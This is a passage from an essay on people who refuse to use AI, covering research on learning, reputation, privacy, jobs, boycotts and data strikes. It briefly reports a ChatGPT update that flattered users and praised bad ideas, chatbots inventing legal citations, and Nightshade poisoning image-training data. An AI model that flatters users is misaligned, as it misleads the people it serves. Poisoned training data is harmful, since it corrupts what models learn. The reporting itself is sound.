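The size of these effects is hard to believe. The 20 percent fall amounts to 1.4 standard deviations, which would put an average student behind more than nine in ten of her peers. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging across subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the effect is about half as large within a single subject, but even that would put her behind three-quarters of them. Students also chose when to start using AI, and one who was losing interest in school might both hand her homework to a chatbot and do worse in exams. The students who kept up their homework time had similar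 earlier grades to the rest, but they may have been more conscientious. I would trust the direction of the result more than its size, since the Turkish trial found an effect in the same direction.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ten years of American records from an online mathematics platform. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, they concluded that generative AI had cut both study time and the knowledge students built. They inferred AI use instead of observing it, but the change disappeared when students worked under supervision, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*.

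Ordinary ChatGPT can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations (about 6 percentage points) higher on a test straight afterwards, and were still ahead a week later. Only 16 percent of them used AI to draft answers, while 44 percent asked it to explain difficult ideas. They also broke the test rules more often than the other students, so cheating could explain some of the immediate gain.

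*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a larger trial with more than 6,000 American middle-school students. Those with an AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. FutureEd reports that Philip Oreopoulos, the trial's lead researcher, saw hints of "some positive value against no AI at all".

A student who asks a chatbot for explanations and does the exercises herself therefore seems to lose little and may gain. But most of the Chinese students didn't use it that way. Someone who doubts she would stick to asking for explanations may find it easier to avoid the chatbot altogether.

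### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar trial for Anthropic with 52 programmers. All of them had used AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. A randomly chosen half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

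On a 27-point quiz, the AI group scored about 50 percent and the group without AI about 65. (Anthropic's summary gives 67 percent for the second group, but the gap was 4.15 points, or 15 percentage points.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The group without AI took about 25 minutes on average, compared with 23 for the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

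Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
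| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33 percent, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69 percent, slightly above the 65 percent for the group without AI. This doesn't show that careful use protects skills as well as refusal does, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers who would have scored above 65 percent without any AI. A trial could settle this by randomly telling some people to ask only for explanations.

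The quiz came right after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would remain after a month of working with Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which need fewer questions from the user. Agents would also save more time, so refusing them would slow a learner by more than the two minutes seen in this trial.

It was also hard to get programmers to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35 percent of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

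Longer records suggest that the effect differs between people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to teams in two elite competitions. Among recent users who reached one of these competitions, those who had shifted more towards AI-like practice did better without AI. The researchers suggest that qualifying filters out people who let AI replace practice. These are correlations, and people may have turned to AI because they were improving slowly.

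### Doctors who learned before AI

Experienced workers could lose skills they already have, rather than fail to learn them. The most cited evidence on them concerns non-generative AI software that spots growths in live video of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced this software in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors couldn't opt out.

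The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. If the two groups of patients were alike, about one in 17 of the later patients left with adenomas that the same doctors would have found before.

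The later group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the groups could still differ in other ways, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

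A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. In it, 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
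| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before (range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69 (range 0.53 to 0.89). A modest decline would fit both studies, but the Norwegian data make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least once doctors have stopped using AI.

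Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If that is the explanation, using AI only on some days may be the worst arrangement for the days without it, since doctors get used to waiting for the software to mark a spot. The solicitor's selective use is different because she keeps AI out of client letters altogether.

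A doctor who refuses the software also gives up its help. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they didn't. If those gains hold in ordinary practice, a doctor who refuses AI would have a detection rate eight points lower all the time, to avoid a drop of perhaps six points on days when the software is off. But the gains may not hold for experienced doctors. The Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI, and neither did doctors in a trial at Zhou's hospital.

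Trainees may even learn from the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

### What colleagues think of AI users

People who avoid AI also avoid being judged for using it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected colleagues to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and they were right. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an earlier poster (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), found that people rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got help from another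 source or no help.

The penalty for using AI depends on who is judging. In a hiring task that rewarded good choices, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates who did. Reif and colleagues also found that the penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues asked reviewers to assess the same code. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Both groups use AI less than others, and some of them may have noticed how colleagues react to its use.

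These results can be reconciled with the CV experiment by Stephany and colleagues, in which AI skills helped candidates get interviews, because knowing how to use AI is a skill, whereas getting help from it can look like avoiding effort. The evaluator mattered in that experiment too, as AI skills counted for much less with recruiters who seldom used AI. A refuser's reputation is therefore safest with a boss who doesn't use AI either. Such bosses are getting rarer, and leaders were the most frequent users in Gallup's February poll.

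Refusing AI protects a reputation only if other people believe the refusal, which is why some illustrators record themselves drawing. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, notes that the penalty for using AI can lead employees to hide their use. None of these experiments tested how colleagues judge someone who openly refuses AI, which could seem principled in some offices and obstructive in others.

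### Invented citations in court

Lawyers' AI errors are unusually well documented because judges write about them. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked about the citations, the lawyers stood by them and sent in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. He fined them and their firm $5,000.

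The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a software vendor. The list grew by about five cases a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

Charlotin includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, whether or not it imposed a penalty, and a few where AI use was only alleged. People representing themselves account for most of the American cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, which the programmer Willison quoted in October 2025. If that still held a year later, fewer than 750 of the American cases involved lawyers. The United States has roughly 1.3 million lawyers, so only about one in 1,700 would have appeared on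 the list, though courts surely miss some invented citations.

The penalties can be much larger than in 2023. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York, who had ended a lawyer's case as a punishment, also ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator, the most any Canadian court or tribunal had ordered for fabricated AI citations, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Clients can suffer too. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that included police testimony ChatGPT had invented.

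A lawyer who uses AI but looks up and reads every case before citing it is as safe from invented cases as one who doesn't use it. Checking uses up some of the time AI saves, and it is still necessary with specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools.

Refusing to use AI isn't complete protection. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited AI-invented authorities. The judge fined only two of them, because the third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A lawyer who avoids AI but signs other people's work has to check it as carefully as if she had used a chatbot herself.

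### Personal data

If a person never types something into a chatbot, it can't end up in the company's record of her chats. This matters most for things she would have told nobody else, such as a worry about her health or a plan to sue her employer. According to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), a federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. Privilege keeps confidential talks between a client and a lawyer out of evidence. Someone who describes her case to a chatbot, rather than only to her lawyer, may therefore be giving the other side something to use.

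Using AI tools selectively can protect almost as much as avoiding them. A solicitor who has a chatbot summarise published judgments but writes her own client letters reveals little, because the judgments are public and the secrets are in the letters. People with the right equipment can also run a model on their own computer, so their questions never reach an AI company.

Abstaining can't stop other people from entering her information into AI tools. Her doctor may use AI to write up notes, a client may use it to transcribe their meetings, and a friend may paste in her message to ask how to reply. The "sabotage" in Writer's survey included entering confidential company information into public AI tools, and some of that information must concern customers and colleagues.

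Her information reaches a chatbot if even one of these people enters it. Suppose ten people regularly handle it, and each has a 20 percent chance of entering some of it into a chatbot this year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The 20 percent is invented, but even at 7 percent each, the chance would be above half.

She can reduce the risk by asking her lawyer and her doctor whether they use AI and whether she can decline. She has less control over what she has already published, since AI companies train models on text and pictures from the web.

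### Whether refusing keeps a job

Some people refuse AI because they don't want to help it replace them. Suppose an accounting firm has 80 sets of accounts to finish each week. Without AI a bookkeeper finishes eight and the firm needs ten bookkeepers. With AI each finishes ten, so the firm needs eight. If one of them refuses AI, the firm needs 8.2:

8 sets by the refuser + 72 sets by colleagues at 10 each = 1 + 7.2 bookkeepers

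Her refusal saves a fifth of a job, though not necessarily hers, because she now produces less than anyone else. If all ten bookkeepers refused, the firm would still need ten people, as long as its clients didn't leave for a cheaper competitor. It would also need ten if they all used AI and lower prices brought in enough clients to raise the work to 100 sets a week.

Refusing to use AI can protect a person's income when her customers want work made without it, as with an illustrator whose publishers ban AI. Refusing won't help a translator whose clients only want the cheapest acceptable text.

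Collective limits avoid the main weakness of individual refusal, because workers who keep to them don't fall behind their colleagues. But the limits workers have won so far, such as those in the screenwriters' 2023 contract, mostly govern how AI is used and don't guarantee a number of jobs. A limit also binds only the employers who agreed to it, so clients can still go to a foreign supplier or generate the text themselves.

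Such limits would save jobs only if AI is removing them. At Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, employees' hours had not fallen by December 2024 compared with other workplaces. A ban on chatbots there would have saved few jobs by then, though it might matter more now that AI agents have arrived.

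## Whether refusal reaches the developers

Some people who refuse to use AI hope that AI companies will change if enough others refuse too. That can only happen if the companies notice, but most of what they measure comes from people who use their products.

### What developers can see

OpenAI and Anthropic analyse their chat logs to learn what people use chatbots for. OpenAI's research also estimated user satisfaction, and technical help, which includes programming, scored lowest of seven categories, according to Fortune (2025). A programmer who stopped using ChatGPT because of its bad code would affect that score only through messages sent before quitting.

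Developers also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and run A/B tests, which give groups of users different versions of a product and compare what the groups do. They pay people to test models, ask departing subscribers why they are leaving, and commission market research. The table applies these methods to the solicitor who writes her own client letters, the teacher who cancelled his subscription and the translator who never opened an account.

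| Source | Solicitor | Teacher | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | The judgments she uploads, but not her letters | His worksheets, until he left | Nothing |
| Ratings and A/B tests | Her reactions to the summaries | Nothing after he left | Nothing |
| Cancellations | Nothing | One, perhaps with a reason | Nothing |
| Paid testing | Only if she takes the job | Only if he takes the job | Only if she takes the job, which is unlikely |
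| Market research | If the survey covers users | If the survey covers former users | If the survey covers non-users |

Market research could reach the translator, but much of it leaves her out. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 Americans for Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers. Zou recruited only people who had used an AI assistant in the past month and weighted their answers to represent AI users rather than the public, which makes sense for a study of which chatbot people choose. Inflection's small survey of non-users is a rare exception.

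Even among people who use AI, people's opinions of a product depend heavily on whether they use it. In Zou's survey, 76 percent of Claude's users put it among their three most trusted chatbots, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, though they may also have chosen it because they already trusted it. Either way, a company that asked only its own customers would get the higher figure.

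### Whose preferences shape the models

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare several answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people prefer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. In their 2022 paper on the work, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone the models would affect.

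In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to Pew's poll questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups whose views the models matched worst. Older people use chatbots least, but this can't have caused the mismatch, because the models were built before most people had seen a chatbot. A more likely cause is who wrote the training text and who rated the answers.

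Users' conversations matter more now that AI companies train on some of them. Egan, Russel and colleagues point out in *Competition in Generative AI* (2026) that these companies generally don't train on business customers' data, which makes consumers especially important for improving the models. Among American consumers, people under 55 are 1.8 times as likely to pay for AI as older people, and those earning more than $200,000 are 1.7 times as likely as those earning less than $50,000.

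Users can often tell a company not to train on their chats. But Zou found that whether people protected their data depended more on what they knew about a company's policy than on how worried they were, so a user who hasn't opted out may not know that she can.

Evaluation has a similar bias. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the votes of people who visit its website to compare two chatbots' answers, and people who avoid chatbots have little reason to go there.

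Developers can ask the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. The organisers selected people who already knew something about generative AI, which probably excluded some of those who avoid it.

### How missing non-users change the result

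Suppose a company adds a feature that lets its chatbot remember every past conversation. In a town of 1,000 adults, 500 use the chatbot. Eighty percent of users approve of the feature, compared with 20 percent of non-users.

Users who approve: 0.8 × 500 = 400
Non-users who approve: 0.2 × 500 = 100
Approval in the whole town: (400 + 100) / 1,000 = 50 percent

The company's data would show 80 percent approval, 30 points too high. The error equals the share of non-users multiplied by the difference in approval between the two groups (0.5 × 60 points). It shrinks as more people use the chatbot, but a company can't calculate it from usage data, which include neither number.

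Quitting in protest makes the error worse. If 50 of the 100 users who dislike the feature close their accounts, approval among the remaining users rises to 89 percent (400 / 450), though nobody in the town has changed their mind. Counting messages instead of people can also inflate approval. If users who like the feature send ten messages a day and the others send two, 95 percent of the original users' messages come from people who like it.

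Ratings can mislead developers even about the users who give them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and praise bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained and posted examples online. The company later explained that the update had done well in its A/B tests, though some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

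### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways dissatisfied customers can respond to a company. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers pay attention to exit because the company loses money, but they don't learn from it what went wrong. Complaints can explain the problem but are easier to ignore.

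AI companies find cancellations especially hard to interpret because so many subscribers leave anyway. Using payment card data on 174 million American consumers, Egan and colleagues found that only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers to the major AI providers were still paying a year later. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, contrasts this with business software companies, which typically keep 91 percent of their revenue from existing customers, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. A few thousand people leaving on principle would be hard to spot among millions who left because they forgot what they were paying for or found something better.

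Hirschman also noticed that exit can fail when dissatisfied customers move between competing companies. Each company loses some customers and gains its rivals' unhappy ones, so none has a reason to improve. The AI market looks vulnerable to this. Egan and colleagues found that consumers care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all, and that they switch more often when a company releases a major new model.

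The translator never signed up, so she can't leave. A company may want her business, but it can't tell her apart from the bus driver from its records, and it will probably spend its marketing money on people who are easier to persuade.

Someone who refuses to use AI tools can still complain to the developers. Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the company believes the person might leave, but a refuser has no subscription to cancel. She may have more influence by appealing to people who can withhold something from the company, such as subscribers, publishers or legislators.

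### Why use is not endorsement

Someone can use a product and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first measured how much money each student would want for deactivating an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Then they asked how much students would pay, or want to be paid, if the other participating students at their university deactivated too.

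In a 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to quit on their own but would have paid $28 for everyone to quit, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. About 64 percent of TikTok's active users and 48 percent of Instagram's would have been better off if nobody had used the platform. They used it partly because staying off while their friends were on it was worse than using it.

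In a usage log, all these students would look like satisfied customers. The usual economic method would also count them as satisfied, because it values a product by how much a person would need to be paid to give it up while others keep it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) used choice experiments to estimate how much Americans would need to be paid to give up generative AI, and found that the total was far more than the industry's American revenue. Frequent users valued it most. If some of them value AI because their classmates or competitors have it, this kind of estimate counts the pressure on them as a benefit.

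AI could trap people in the same way, but the social media results don't prove that it does. Students missed their friends when they left TikTok. An illustrator whose clients expect work at AI speed is under pressure from competitors instead, and she would get her old deadlines back if everyone stopped using AI. But a person who uses a chatbot to understand a medical letter would lose that help if everyone had to stop. A university could test this by asking students how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a term, first alone and then with their whole class.

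### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT, started after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that more than 17,000 people had pledged to cancel or said they had done so. OpenAI had not responded publicly.

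The QuitGPT campaign grew quickly at the end of February 2026. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to put its models on classified military networks. *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* (Farrant, 2026) reports that by 2 March QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million people had taken action, including people who had only signed up on its website or shared a post. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gives a later total of 2.5 million, which would be about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

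Some accounts turned these totals into cancellations. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* has 1.5 million people cancelling paid subscriptions, and *Raving Against the Machine* has more than four million. Card data make both hard to believe, unless most of the people lived outside the United States. Egan and colleagues found that 2.4 percent of American consumers were paying OpenAI in April 2026, or about 6.4 million people if that holds for all adults. If another 1.5 million had just cancelled, the boycott would have removed about a fifth of subscribers:

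1.5 / (6.4 + 1.5) = 19 percent

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracks Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Of those who weren't also paying for Claude, 19.6 percent had left for any reason by the end of June. A boycott of four million Americans would have had to cause nearly every cancellation in those six months. YipitData may miss some cancellations, and Egan and colleagues found lower retention, so a sizeable boycott is possible, but one that large is unlikely.

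App data show a sharp but short reaction. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks apps, found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT on 28 February were nearly four times the previous day's. From then until 3 March they averaged three times their usual level. Deleting the app doesn't close an account, and some of these people probably kept using ChatGPT in a web browser. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

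A lasting effect on ChatGPT is harder to find. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of daily users among the seven biggest chatbot apps at 38.7 percent in March, down from almost 52 percent six months earlier. But March was the fourth straight month of decline, and Fortune (2026) had reported in early February that ChatGPT was losing ground to Gemini. Downloads of ChatGPT rose 8 percent in March.

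Claude gained users, though the boycott was only one cause. Surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that weekly use of Claude among American adults rose from 3.0 percent to 4.4 percent, then held at 4.3 percent, over three waves in March and April. According to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026), Claude's sharpest growth in new paying subscribers came between late January and the end of February, mostly before OpenAI's deal. EMARKETER also credits new products and viral marketing.

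OpenAI responded within days. By 3 March it was renegotiating the contract, according to a later Fortune article (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company should not have rushed the deal. The new wording, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes, barred intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services.

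Publicity probably mattered more than lost subscriptions. Cancellations could not do much to revenue in three days, and in that time OpenAI also faced hostile press coverage and a rival at the top of the download charts. Staff at OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits. The uninstalls added to the publicity because journalists reported them. OpenAI kept the contract, and there is no sign that the campaign changed anything about Brockman's donations, its original complaint. The campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

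Hirschman put boycotts on the border between exit and voice, because boycotters leave, explain why and offer to come back. That made these departures easier to interpret than ordinary cancellations. But QuitGPT asked people to switch chatbots, and its suggestions included Gemini and Claude. The translator had no subscription to cancel, though she could share QuitGPT's posts.

### Recall, Copilot and Firefox

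Microsoft changed its Recall feature before any customer could refuse it. Recall takes frequent screenshots of a Windows user's activity so that the user can search them later. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 for release on 18 June. Security researchers soon showed that malicious software could read the text Recall stored, and Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft for an explanation. On 7 June Microsoft changed Recall to stay off unless the user turned it on, and added encryption. A week later it postponed the release, which came in April 2025. Nobody had yet been able to opt out, so Microsoft must have been responding to public criticism and to what it feared would follow.

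Refusal could have played a larger part with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In November 2025 the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, wrote that Windows was becoming an "agentic" operating system, and received many hostile replies. In March 2026 Microsoft said it would remove some Copilot buttons from programs such as Notepad and Photos. People who ignore those buttons are still Windows customers, so Microsoft can count how rarely they click them. Outsiders don't have those counts and can't tell whether the complaints or the unused buttons led to the decision.

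Like Duolingo, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, changed its plans after complaints about something its chief executive wrote. On 16 December 2025 its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, announced that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". Users objected, and within days Mozilla promised a way to turn off all the AI. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, has a single setting that blocks its current generative AI features and any that Mozilla adds later.

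The promise came before many people could have switched browsers, which again suggests that it was a response to complaints. But the complaints mattered more because users might leave. Firefox has only a few percent of the browser market, most of its users chose it over the browser that came with their computer, and they can replace it in minutes.

An off-switch also lets a developer distinguish refusal from non-use, since someone who never clicks on an AI feature may not have noticed it. Mozilla could count the people who block AI in Firefox, except those who don't share usage data. The count would still miss people who mildly dislike AI but never open the settings. They are better off with Microsoft's eventual approach to Recall, which leaves the feature off until the user turns it on.

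### Withholding work from training

The translator has never used a chatbot, but if she has published translations online, AI companies may have trained on them, so she still has something to withhold. *Data Leverage* (2020), by Nicholas Vincent and colleagues, uses the term "data strike" for withholding or deleting data so that a company has less to train on. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes data strikes as a kind of digital boycott, meant to protect privacy and put public pressure on companies.

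The main weakness of a data strike is that a model loses little when it loses a little data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls very slowly as its training text grows, roughly as the amount of text raised to the power −0.095. By that rule, the effect of a strike would be:

10 percent of the text withheld: 0.9^−0.095 = 1.01, or 1 percent more error
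50 percent of the text withheld: 0.5^−0.095 = 1.07, or 7 percent more error

Strikers can do more damage if they hold most of the data on one subject, as the illustrators working in a particular style might. They can also give their data to a competitor. In simulations that Vincent and Brent Hecht published in 2021, a small rival that received data from 20 percent of users could sometimes get 80 percent of the way to the original company's best performance. The result also shows a weakness of data strikes, since the first fifth of the data can provide most of the performance.

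Refusal can also come too late, because deleting a picture doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it or from copies other people have made. *Data Leverage* therefore argues that data strikes depend on how far the law can force companies to retrain or delete their models. It gives a more hopeful account of organising strikes, because online protests often spread without central leadership.

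Artists have withheld a lot of work from AI training, but it is a small share of the total. By March 2023 the start-up Spawning had collected requests to keep 80 million artworks out of the next version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Earlier versions had drawn on a collection of 5.85 billion images. If all 80 million had been in it, the requests would have removed 1.4 percent. Most came through art websites acting for their members, so they don't show how many artists personally chose to refuse. The developer, Stability AI, had agreed in December 2022 to honour such requests, after months of public anger. That anger probably explains its decision better than the loss of so few pictures.

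*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the instructions that websites give to the programs that collect text for AI training. Within a year, sites had put off limits about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important sources. Many of those sources were news publishers, and some have since sold AI companies the right to use their articles. These publishers had archives that developers wanted and lawyers who could sue, which a single illustrator usually lacks.

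Some artists alter their work instead of hiding it. A program called Nightshade makes changes to a picture that people barely notice but that teach an AI model the wrong thing, such as that a dog is a cat. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days in January 2024. In its creators' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what a model had learned about one subject. But in 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, a tool that detects these changes and removes most of them, so AI developers may be able to clean the pictures before training on them. Some fan fiction writers have tried a cruder tactic, deliberately writing explicit stories for AI companies to collect, as Taylor and colleagues note. Others have taken their stories offline.

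Hollywood writers and actors won limits on AI in their 2023 strikes by withholding their labour, which the studios needed every day. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) cites the strikes as a success for people whose work can serve as training data, but the strikers did not win by withholding data.
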